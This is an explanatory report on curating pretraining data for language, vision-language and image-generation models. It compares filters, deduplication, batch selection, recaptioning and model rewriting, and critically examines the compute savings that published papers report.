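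The choice of good examples had a large effect on the CORE score. With models of 7 billion parameters, the question-and-answer examples gave a score of 41.0, a mixture similar to the one behind GPT-3 gave 37.5, and Wikipedia gave 35.7. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

Comparisons between classifiers can be misleading if the models that supply the ratings also differ. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports better results with its own filter than with the FineWeb-Edu method, but calls the comparison inconclusive for this reason.

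### DataComp-LM's controlled comparison

Most comparisons of corpora also involve different models or training methods. Li and colleagues designed DataComp-LM to avoid this. Participants choose data from a common pool, train a model on it with a fixed recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks. Experiments come in five sizes, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The team ran 416 baseline experiments and found that small runs predict the results of larger ones fairly well. Across ten curation methods, the correlation with scores from 7-billion-parameter models was 0.84 for the smallest models and 0.98 for 2.8-billion-parameter models.

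The table compares several filters applied to the same text, using 1.4-billion-parameter models.

| Filter | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Keeping pages that many others link to | 26.1 |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keeping text with low perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

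Keeping heavily linked pages and using the embedding classifier both gave lower scores than rules and deduplication alone, though the embedding classifier's scores were only slightly lower. Li and colleagues could not thoroughly study how scores vary between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

In its largest test, DataComp-LM trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, against 66.2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute, approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens, was 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the DataComp-LM model and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, or 6.6 times as much.

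That ratio is not a compute multiplier, because the model trained with less compute scored slightly lower. It also scored lower on CORE, at 57.1 against 57.6. Meta trained its model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far beyond the ratio that minimises loss for a given compute budget. The corrected scaling law predicts that, on identical data, Llama's extra compute would lower the loss by only about 0.04. But that is slightly more than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which differed by seven points on MMLU, so the data probably did make up for a real disadvantage. Web filtering cannot explain the whole result, since the final run also used code and mathematics.

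Smaller runs by the same team allow a cleaner comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of the DataComp-LM corpus scored 44.1 on CORE and 38.3% on MMLU. Another trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3%. The compute multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is therefore more than 2 on both measures at this size. Karpathy also used CORE but found no such gain when he tried the DataComp-LM corpus in nanochat, so the multiplier evidently does not hold for every model and recipe.

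### Selecting text by perplexity

A small language model can also filter text. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens from a corpus, then measured how well it predicted each remaining document. They used this measure, called perplexity, to select half of those documents, and trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on them. One team member works for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation.

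For The Pile, the best half to keep was the text with the highest perplexity. For Dolma, which is mostly web pages, it was the text in the middle of the range. Li and colleagues got good results by keeping low-perplexity text, but they measured perplexity with a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and research papers, so low perplexity meant that a page resembled those sources. When the model is trained on the corpus itself, low perplexity may only mean that the text is repetitive or formulaic.

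Filtering raised the larger model's average score on 33 tests by 2.0 points with The Pile and 0.6 points with Dolma. Models trained on the filtered text matched the unfiltered baseline in 12–31% fewer steps. However, training the small model and scoring the documents also takes compute. Using the usual approximations, this overhead is about 5% of the compute for the 3-billion-parameter run, well below the saving. For the 1-billion-parameter run, it is about 25%, which cancels the whole saving unless the developer uses the filtered text for more than one model.

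Ankner and colleagues also found that loss on the original corpus can be a misleading measure of how well filtering works. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, filtering worsened perplexity on held-out text from 7.8 to 8.5 but raised the average test score from 13.7 to 15.6. Perplexity worsened because the filtered text no longer resembled the original corpus.

### Mixing web text with other sources

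Developers usually add books, research papers, code and reference works to the filtered web pages. Whether this helps depends on how good the web text already is. Li and colleagues trained models on several web corpora and replaced a third of each with material from sources like Wikipedia, books and the code site GitHub. The CORE score rose by 2.2 points for C4 but fell by 1.2 points for their own filtered corpus.

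That result concerns general language tasks. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* notes that large web crawls contain little code, so a model trained only on web pages is unlikely to be competitive at programming. Li and colleagues therefore added code and mathematics to the training data for their largest run.

Developers can choose the proportions by experiment. Ankner and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses a small model to estimate how much there is to learn from each source and adjusts the shares to match. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for Marin, a project that trains language models openly. The team combined 152 datasets and removed duplicates and text that contained benchmark answers. It then sorted the documents into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality levels.

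The team trained just over 1,000 small models, giving the groups different weights in each run. It then fitted a regression to predict benchmark scores from the weights and used it to choose the final mixture. This lets developers repeat valuable documents and still include some ordinary web text. But the weights are only as good as the benchmarks, and the procedure assumes the best mixture for small models also suits a large one.

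### What the benchmark gains leave out

Most of these methods use multiple-choice tests to decide what counts as good data, so they may favour text that resembles exam questions. The gains can also be uneven, as shown in *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which combined the two approaches to classification. Wang, Fu and colleagues trained fastText on pages that language models had rated highly, as well as on instructions with answers, textbooks and other educational material. They then used it to select about 1 trillion English tokens from FineWeb.

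They also reduced the compute needed to check candidate data by taking a 1-billion-parameter model that had nearly finished training and giving it 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate dataset. Each check took about 110 H100 hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model. The starting model had already processed 1.1 trillion tokens, so if its training is counted at the same compute per token, the method saves GPU time only after about 12 checks.

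Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens from each corpus:

| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier questions | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| PIQA, on everyday physical tasks | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

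The two ARC tests account for two-thirds of Ultra-FineWeb's average gain over FineWeb and nearly all of FineWeb-Edu's. These tests cover school science, so choosing a corpus by its average score alone would mostly mean choosing better performance in that subject. FineWeb-Edu did worse than unfiltered FineWeb on five of the nine tests. When Wang and colleagues kept only text that several classifiers had approved, the average rose again, to 46.3, but HellaSwag and PIQA scores fell below FineWeb's.

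The gains could also come from filters selecting pages that contain the test questions. Li and colleagues removed text that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag and trained a model on the rest. Its scores did not fall, so direct copies do not seem to explain their gains on those two tests. Other filters may still have this problem. A 2026 paper by Nathan Godey and colleagues on English and French data, highlighted by Common Crawl, found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination. This is plausible because a classifier is likely to rate a page of exam questions with answers as highly educational.

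Filtering also changes the mix of subjects in the data. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than one trained on FineWeb, but did worse on broad web text and Reddit. A developer building a tutor might welcome this change, but one building a general assistant would need to replace some of what the classifier removed.

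### When a long run needs more text

The $250 model needs only 20 billion tokens, so its developer can discard nearly all the available text and still have enough, but Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Su and colleagues criticize the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM for each removing about 90% of the text, and report that about 80% of what remains is near-duplicates. They estimate that FineWeb-Edu has 0.2 trillion unique tokens and DataComp-LM's corpus has 1 trillion. A run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through FineWeb-Edu's unique text about 75 times or DataComp-LM's 15 times, and they cite earlier research showing that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

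Each classifier recognises only some of the good text, so Su and colleagues scored every page with three classifiers and kept its highest score. They divided the pages into 20 groups and tested each group by adding it to the training data of a partly trained model. The resulting corpus has 4.4 trillion unique tokens from the web and 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rewriting web pages.

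An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens from the whole corpus scored 53.0% on MMLU, against 53.4% for one trained on DataComp-LM's corpus. Training on a smaller, high-quality part raised the score to 59.0%, but almost half of that part is rewritten text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from this corpus, scored 70.3% on MMLU, five points above Llama 3.1 8B, though its average lead across ten tests was only half a point.

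Atlantic-CC, released in December 2026, is arguably the strongest open web corpus of the year. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model. The model reads a page's HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either produces clean text or rejects the page. From the same raw pages, this yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DataComp-LM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

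Running a language model over the whole web would be expensive, so the project trained three small models to imitate it. Their decisions about which pages to keep match the original model's 94.6% of the time. The project used them to produce the final corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, which is enough for a training run the size of Llama 3's without repeating the corpus.

The project tested its data with models of up to 2.9 billion parameters, measuring loss per byte so that how a model divides text into tokens does not affect the result. The language model's own selection lowered this loss by up to 12.9% compared with the two older corpora. The small models' selection lowered the best result by a further 5.3–9.1% for the two larger model sizes. By comparison, doubling the training tokens of the $250 model lowers its loss by about 3%, although on different text. These gains are large, but the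 models were far smaller than those that need 17 trillion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) even found that, with small pools and enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions.

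## Choosing and captioning images

A text filter judges only text, but a filter for image–caption pairs must also check that the two match. A pair can be useless even when the picture and the sentence are both good, because the sentence may describe something else. Web datasets usually take their captions from alt text, the description that a page's code attaches to an image, which is often a file name, a product code or a slogan. Most image curation therefore starts by measuring how well each caption fits its picture, using a model trained on captioned pictures.

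### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows u and v:

s = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

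At each training step, the model compares every image in a batch with every caption in that batch. The similarities below are invented, and each image's own caption is on the diagonal.

| Image | "Water butt under a gutter" | "Cat asleep on a sofa" | "IMG_2041" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water butt | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Cat | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Bridge | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The model converts each row into probabilities. For image i, the probability it gives to the right caption is

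pᵢ = exp(k sᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(k sᵢⱼ)

where k is a scale that the model learns. With k = 10, the water butt gets 0.84 and the bridge 0.55. As with text, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.17 for the water butt and 0.60 for the bridge. The model does the same down each column, to match captions to images, and averages the results. Training then raises the similarities on the diagonal and lowers the others. The bridge has the larger loss, so it has more influence on the update, even though all it can teach is that bridges go with file names.

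A trained CLIP can also classify images without labelled examples. A researcher writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the caption closest to the image. Researchers usually score a CLIP model by its accuracy at this task on the thousand categories of ImageNet.

### One model filters data for the next

The same similarity can serve as a filter. LAION, a non-profit, used it to build public datasets from Common Crawl. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of these, LAION-2B, kept a pair if the caption was in English and OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity above 0.28. In the table above, the water butt and the cat would pass and the bridge would not. LAION-2B contained 2.3 billion pairs, which became the training data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

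LAION-2B has more than five times as many image-text pairs as the private dataset used to train OpenAI's CLIP, but it produced a weaker model. With the same architecture and compute, a model trained on LAION-2B scores 73.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for one trained on OpenAI's data. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) suggest that the model used to filter a dataset may limit how good the models trained on it can be. This is plausible, since a correct caption can score too low to be kept if the filtering model barely knows the subject.

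### DataComp's fixed recipe

LAION-2B and OpenAI's data differ in both source and filter, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Gadre and colleagues built DataComp to isolate the filter's effect. They found about 88 billion image links with alt text in Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion image-text pairs. After removing unsafe material and near-copies of test images, they kept a random 12.8 billion pairs as the pool to be filtered. DataComp-LM later copied this design for text.

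As in DataComp-LM, participants choose the data but not the training recipe, which here produces a CLIP model. The number of pairs processed, counting repeats, is also fixed, so a smaller subset is repeated more times and every run at a given size costs the same. A run at the smallest of the four sizes takes four hours on one A100 chip. A run at the largest takes 81 hours on 512 of them, or about $83,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

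The table gives results at the largest size, in per cent. Retrieval means finding the caption that belongs to an image, or the reverse.

| Subset of the pool | Pairs | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
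| Top 30% that also resemble ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

A model trained on the best subset, DataComp-1B, beats OpenAI's CLIP by 3.7 points on ImageNet with the same training compute. It also beats the 78.5% scored by a model trained on LAION-2B with nine times the compute. That suggests a compute multiplier of more than nine over LAION-2B at this accuracy. But the LAION-2B run used a larger network, and a different split between network size and training length might have used the extra compute better.

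Part of the ImageNet gain comes from choosing training images that resemble ImageNet's, which helps less on other tasks. To build DataComp-1B, the researchers sorted images into 100,000 groups by their embeddings and kept only the groups that were the closest match for at least one ImageNet training image. Compared with filtering by CLIP similarity alone, adding this step raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points but the average across 38 tasks by only 1.3. LAION's simpler filtering rule still did better on retrieval.

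The equal-compute comparison also leaves out the compute used for scoring. The team scored the pool with a CLIP of the same size as the one it then trained, and the pool has as many pairs as the training run processes. Since running a model takes a third of the compute of training it, scoring adds about a third to the compute of a single run. Scoring also requires an existing CLIP, and OpenAI's took as much compute to train as the new model did. This extra compute matters little to a team that downloads the finished DataComp-1B, and the scores can be reused for any number of later runs.

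### Why a more accurate model can be a worse filter

Fang and colleagues filtered the same pool of data with many published CLIP models and trained a new model on each result. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on the data it selected. One filter worked as well as OpenAI's although its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower. A developer therefore can't assume that using each new CLIP model to filter data for the next will keep improving the models.

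A filter's usefulness depended on how clean its training data was. The team began with 10 million image-text pairs from a high-quality collection, replaced a growing share of them with raw web pairs, and trained a filter on each mixture. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily as the share of raw pairs rose. Their usefulness as filters fell much more abruptly. Once even a small share of the pairs was raw, the data they selected was only slightly better than unfiltered data. A likely reason is that a model trained on mismatched pairs learns to tolerate them, which does limited harm to its ability to recognise objects but leaves it unable to judge reliably whether a caption matches its image.

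This led to data filtering networks, small models trained only to filter. The best was a CLIP model that started from OpenAI's weights. The team trained it on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then briefly on ImageNet and two collections of carefully captioned photographs. They used it to score every pair in the DataComp pool and kept the top 15%, about 1.9 billion pairs. A model trained on these with DataComp's largest recipe reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points higher than with DataComp-1B. A larger pool, a larger network and a longer run raised the figure to 84.4%.

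The gain is again mostly on ImageNet, since the 38-task average rose only from 66.3% to 66.9%. In a smaller experiment, the brief extra training on ImageNet and the captioned photographs raised the new model's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but its average only from 55.0% to 56.0%. Tuning a filter on a benchmark's training images steers the whole dataset towards that benchmark, even if the final model never trains on those images.

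By DataComp's figures, a network of this filter's size needs about a twelfth as much compute per pair as the model it filters for. Scoring the pool therefore takes about 3% of the training run's compute, and Fang and colleagues put training the filter at under 2%. Filtering saves much more compute than this. A smaller CLIP trained on the filtered data scored 76.2% on ImageNet with a quarter of the training compute of OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 75.5%.

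Checking the 357 million verified captions would cost $3.6 million at one cent each, more than 40 times the price of DataComp's largest run. Apple, where the team worked, has not released the captions. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) tried to rebuild the filter from public data. At DataComp's second-smallest size, models trained on its selections reached 34.2% on ImageNet, compared with 37.1% for the original filter and 29.7% for DataComp's own best filter. The method therefore works without the private captions, but they account for a good part of its lead over DataComp's filter.

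Verified pairs are also more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. A model trained on the 357 million verified pairs together with data selected using OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.4%, four points below the model trained on the new filter's selections. Adding the verified pairs to the new filter's selections made almost no difference.

### Removing images that mean the same thing

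A similarity filter scores each image-caption pair separately, so it will keep ten thousand good photographs of the same tourist sight if their captions are accurate. MinHash cannot find these repeats because it detects shared sequences of words, and two photographs of the same sight may not share a single pixel. SemDeDup, a 2023 method for semantic deduplication, compares embeddings instead.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia applied it to video:

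1. Compute an embedding for every clip. Nvidia reused the ones from its earlier filtering step.
2. Sort the embeddings into 10,000 groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each item with the nearest of a set of centres and moves the centres until they settle.
3. Measure the distance between every two clips within each group.
4. Where clips are close enough to count as duplicates, keep the one with the highest resolution.

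Grouping makes the comparison practical. A hundred million clips form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, but if they fall evenly into 10,000 groups, only about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs share a group. However, grouping misses duplicates that fall into different groups.

Nvidia removed about 30% of its training data this way. Removing repeats saves money only if the model reaches its target in fewer steps, because training for the same number of steps costs the same whether or not the examples repeat. Developers also have to judge how much to remove, since the distance threshold they set determines whether two views of a bridge in different weather count as a repeat or a useful variation.

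### Choosing batches during training

All these methods finish before training starts, but the value of an example changes as the model learns. Joint example selection, or JEST, chooses examples while the model trains. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, scored candidates with two models: the one in training, called the learner, and a finished reference model trained on a smaller, carefully curated dataset. The score is

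learnability = learner's loss − reference's loss

The losses below are invented.

| Pair | Learner's loss | Reference's loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a correct caption | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bridge captioned "IMG_2041" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Rare orchid with a correct caption | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The learner already gets the cat right, and no model can predict the bridge's caption, which is a file name. The orchid is worth training on because the learner gets it wrong but the reference model gets it right, so a model can learn it. Choosing images by the learner's loss alone would favour the bridge, so that simpler rule tends to do harm on noisy web data.

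In CLIP-style training, the loss for a pair also depends on the other pairs in the batch. Matching a picture of an orchid to its caption requires more detail when the other pictures show orchids than when they show cats. JEST therefore builds each batch in stages. It draws a first chunk of pairs by their individual scores. It then rescores the remaining candidates given the pairs already in the batch and draws another chunk, repeating these two steps until it has 16 chunks of 2,048 pairs. The candidates come from a super-batch that can be ten times as large as the final batch.

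When JEST discarded 80% of each super-batch, it reached the same accuracy after 1 billion examples as an ordinary run did after 3 billion. At that rate, the model scores and discards four pairs for every pair it trains on. Scoring a pair takes a third of the compute of training on it, so the four discarded pairs add 133% to the compute for each step, which matches the overhead that Evans and colleagues report. With a third of the steps at 2.33 times the compute, JEST uses 78% of the original compute. This saving of 22% is much smaller than the threefold saving in examples, and even that assumes that the reference model's scores are already stored.

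The widely quoted results come from a harder comparison, with a model trained on 40 billion examples. Using a better reference model, JEST matched it with 13 times fewer steps. Dividing 13 by the same 2.33 gives a compute saving of about 5.6 times, close to the paper's implied fivefold saving for this version. The tenfold saving comes from another version, Flexi-JEST, which takes 11 times fewer steps. It scores images at a coarser resolution, which cuts the compute used for scoring by 72%, and trains on half of each batch at that resolution. Each step then uses only 10% more compute than an ordinary one.

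Part of that tenfold saving comes from coarse training rather than data selection. Coarse training cuts the compute for a training step to 64% of what full resolution needs, and an ordinary run could use it too. If Flexi-JEST trained at full resolution and still needed 11 times fewer steps, its saving would be about 7.5-fold. A developer starting from scratch would also have to train the reference model and curate its dataset, which has roughly 700 million pairs for the better reference model.

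### Writing new captions

The best data filtering network discards 85% of the pool, and many of the discarded pictures must be good. Recaptioning can save them by replacing their captions, which a filter cannot do. A vision-language model, which is a language model that can also take images as input, describes each picture. For example, it can replace the caption "IMG_2041" with "a stone bridge over a river with two people crossing".

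For CLIP, this turns a misleading example into a useful one. It should matter even more for an image generator, which has to learn what every word in a prompt looks like. If training captions mention only the main subject, the generator cannot learn how words control the background, the number of objects or their positions.

Recaptioning a billion images with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $15,000, less than a fifth of the price of DataComp's largest run, and the captions can be reused. This estimate assumes that the model takes in 250 tokens and writes 50 for each image, at the prices used for the $250 model and with the low efficiency assumed earlier for writing text. Taking in the images would cost about $8,300 and writing the captions about $6,700.

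The new captions can only be as good as the model that writes them. A captioning model can describe objects that are not in the image, and it may write "bridge" where the old alt text named a particular bridge. A developer can limit these problems by keeping some original captions in the mixture. The other operations are still useful after recaptioning. Models had already rewritten many of the answers in MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of questions and answers about images, before curation in a 2026 experiment improved it considerably further.

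### What selection saves on an image generator

Developers can now train some kind of image generator for a tiny fraction of what Google's Parti or OpenAI's DALL-E cost, but the published price is a poor measure of what better data achieved. The price also falls when chips get cheaper, when a new architecture needs fewer operations, when masking part of each training image leaves the network less to process, or when the developer accepts lower resolution or worse pictures.

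The baseline in *Alchemist* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a generator with 300 million parameters, trained for three passes over 30 million pairs from LAION, with no data selection beyond LAION's own. Training took 65 hours on eight A800 chips, or about $1,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is roughly a four-hundredth of the cost of training Parti, mostly because the run was much smaller. At 40% utilisation, it used about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times less than Parti. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline's scores are low, which they attribute to the quality of the data.

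The useful comparison holds the architecture and chips fixed and changes only the pictures. The Alchemist method trains a small network, the rater, to give each image a weight. Alongside it, the team trains two copies of a small generator. One learns from the weighted training images alone, and the other also learns from a separate validation set that represents the desired result. The rule for adjusting the rater's parameters μ is

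μ ← μ − α [L(θ; x) − L(θ̂; x)] ∇W(x)

where W(x) is the weight of image x, α sets the size of the step, and L(θ; x) and L(θ̂; x) are the losses on that image for the copy with validation data and the copy without it. If learning from the validation set made the generator better at image x, the bracket is negative and the weight rises. The method is called meta-gradient selection because it uses gradients, the corrections that normally train a model, to train the judge of the data instead.

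The team assumes that the copy trained without validation data has almost no loss on its own training images, and so drops the second term. The remaining term gives the highest ratings to images with a low loss, which turn out to be plain products on white backgrounds. Training on the top-rated fifth of the images gave an FID of 48.2, much worse than the 20.7 from a random fifth. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of a reference set, so lower is better. The team therefore discards the highest-rated images and samples mostly from the middle and lower-middle of the ranking. Images there have a clear subject and some detail, while those at the very bottom are cluttered.

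The table compares this choice with simpler ones. CLIP-Score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and GenEval checks whether the right objects appear in the right number and place. Costs use the same $2 rate.

| Training images | Cost | FID (lower is better) | CLIP-Score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 million | $1,045 | 17.48 | 0.2336 | 0.2752 |
| Random 15 million | $554 | 19.70 | 0.2220 | 0.2632 |
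| 15 million by aesthetic score | $554 | 17.36 | 0.2299 | 0.2604 |
| 15 million by Alchemist | $554 | 16.20 | 0.2325 | 0.2645 |

Training on the selected half gives a better FID than training on the full dataset, at 53% of the cost, so the compute multiplier is at least 1.9. The full dataset still gives better results on the two measures of how well pictures follow their prompts, so the multiplier there is lower. On GenEval, the selected half is barely better than a random half. Selecting images by a simple aesthetic score, from a small model that predicts how attractive people find a picture, gives two-thirds of the FID gain over random selection.

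Ding and colleagues also report training up to five times faster. A generator trained on the 15 million selected images matches one trained on 15 million random images in a fifth of the time. With 6 million images in each set, training is 2.33 times faster. A random half is a weak baseline, since nobody with 30 million images has to discard half of them at random.

Rating may add significantly to the cost of a single $554 run, because the generator used for rating is the same size as the final one. Larger models also seem to gain less from selection. With 6 million images, selection improved FID by 2.5 points for the 300-million-parameter generator and by 1.4 for one three times that size. The improvement was 0.4 for an existing 3-billion-parameter model that the team only fine-tuned.

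Generated images used as training data also need selection. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found that generators produce too many typical examples of each category and too few unusual ones. They kept synthetic images that resembled real ones but weren't too concentrated around the typical example. Classifiers trained on the selected images performed as well as those trained on real data, with up to 40% fewer synthetic images. This lowers the cost of training the classifier but not of generating the images, since the developer has to generate the rejected ones too.

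### A fourfold saving and a 150-fold one

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that its models came close to the accuracy of leading small models with up to about 150 times less training compute. A controlled experiment in the same paper showed a much smaller reduction.

The team joined a ready-made language model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to a ready-made CLIP-type image encoder, and trained the combination at three sizes on 25 billion tokens of images and text. The baseline data was about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL. For the curated version, the team deduplicated, filtered and reweighted the same examples and added synthetic data, some of it written for particular tasks. Both versions used the same architecture, settings and compute.

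| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Baseline data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 48.9% | 61.9% |
| 2 billion parameters | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 53.8% | 65.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 54.7% | 68.7% |

The scores are averages over 20 public benchmarks. Four of these test whether the model can locate or point to an object from a description, and they account for more than half of the 11.7-point gain at 2 billion parameters. The baseline models' scores on this task varied by more than ten points between otherwise identical runs. The average gain on the other 16 benchmarks is about 6 points. The team had used 11 of the 20 benchmarks to guide its mixture and synthetic data. The gain was 15.4 points on those 11 and 7.2 on the other nine, so curation clearly also helped on benchmarks it had not targeted.

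On the full set of benchmarks, the smallest curated model beats the largest baseline model, which took 4.4 times the compute, so the compute multiplier is above 4.4. Without the four locating tests, the small curated model averages 61.8%. The baseline reaches 59.5% at 2 billion parameters and 62.4% at 4 billion, and interpolating between them gives a multiplier of about 3.7. This is a large saving for a change in data alone, but the estimate is rough. It comes from three model sizes with the number of tokens held fixed, and a longer baseline run might have done better than a larger one.

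The curated models also need less compute to run, because they learned to give shorter answers. DatologyAI's follow-up, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), found that the curated 4-billion-parameter model uses 2.3 times less compute per correct answer than its baseline.

The 150-fold figure compares the curated models with other companies' finished products. By the paper's count, training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B took 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, 145 times as much as the curated model of similar size. But Qwen3.5-4B averages 70.8% and the curated model 68.7%, and a compute multiplier requires equal performance. When performance levels off, the last two points can take a large share of the compute, so even this small gap can make the multiplier look much larger than it is.

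The two models differ in much more than their data. Alibaba's model went through several stages of post-training, and its developers had goals that the average over these 20 benchmarks barely measures. A related model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scores 66.6% on a test that requires comparing several images, while the curated model scores 45.9%. On visual mathematics, the scores are 72.0% and 57.4%. Some of the extra compute presumably went into abilities like these. The ratio therefore reflects differences in training method and developers' goals as well as the effect of curation.

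Joshi and colleagues also count only the compute for tokens used to train language and vision together. They leave out the language model's earlier training, on the grounds that the models being compared have different histories, and their formula has no term for generating the synthetic data. If the language model behind each product had first trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, that training would have taken 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP for 4 billion parameters. Adding this to both sides would reduce the ratio from 145 to 1.4.

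The relevant ratio depends on who is paying. At the prices used earlier, a team that downloads the language model for free spends about $1,400 on the curated run, compared with $200,000 for the joint training of Qwen3.5-4B. Much of that low price is due to the free language model, and training on the uncurated data would cost the same. The value of curation is therefore the improvement in performance over the model trained on uncurated data.

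## Rewriting training text with a model

A language model can rewrite a messy web page for the developer to train on, much as recaptioning replaces a picture's useless caption. Rewriting can keep the page's facts and leave out the clutter, whereas a filter usually has to keep or drop the whole page. The example below is invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | HOME / TIPS / WATER. ur water butt needs a LID or mosquitos lay eggs in it!! drain b4 hard frost, mine split last yr. 20% OFF HOSES click here |
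| Clean prose | A water butt needs a lid, because mosquitoes lay eggs in open water. Drain it before a hard frost, which can split it. |
| Question and answer | Why should you drain a water butt before a hard frost? Water expands as it freezes and can split the butt. |

Both rewrites drop the advert and keep useful advice. A developer that wants a model to learn the advice thoroughly can train it on both rewrites instead of repeating one, so that the wording varies. The last version also includes the fact that water expands as it freezes, which was not on the page. The rewriting model added it from its training.

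### From textbooks to rephrased pages

At first, developers asked models to write training text largely from memory. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a Microsoft programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it for about eight passes over 7 billion tokens of filtered web text and textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5, then briefly on exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the tasks in HumanEval, a test of short programs, among the best published scores at the time. At the prices of the $250 model, that pretraining would cost about $800, excluding the cost of using GPT-3.5. The team withheld some details of how it generated the text.

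Text that a model writes from memory can contain only what the model learned in training. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) gave the model a source page to rewrite, so a much smaller model was good enough. They had Mistral-7B paraphrase passages of up to 300 tokens from C4, in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and mixed the results equally with the original text. Pretraining was about three times faster than on C4 alone. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, against 47.4% for one trained on C4. But C4 is a noisy corpus, and the threefold figure excludes the compute used for rephrasing.

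### Nemotron-CC, BeyondWeb and Kimi K2

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages, choosing the prompt based on each page's quality. The model rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors. For good pages, it also produced question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, extracts and lists of facts. Because the model tended to oversimplify long inputs, the team split documents into shorter segments.

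The team tested both uses with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Rewriting the poor pages raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%, but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2% to 47.1%. In a corpus that repeated the good pages eight times, replacing four of the repeats with rewrites raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%. Su and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have introduced false information when rewriting the poor pages, and they did not check the rewrites against their sources.

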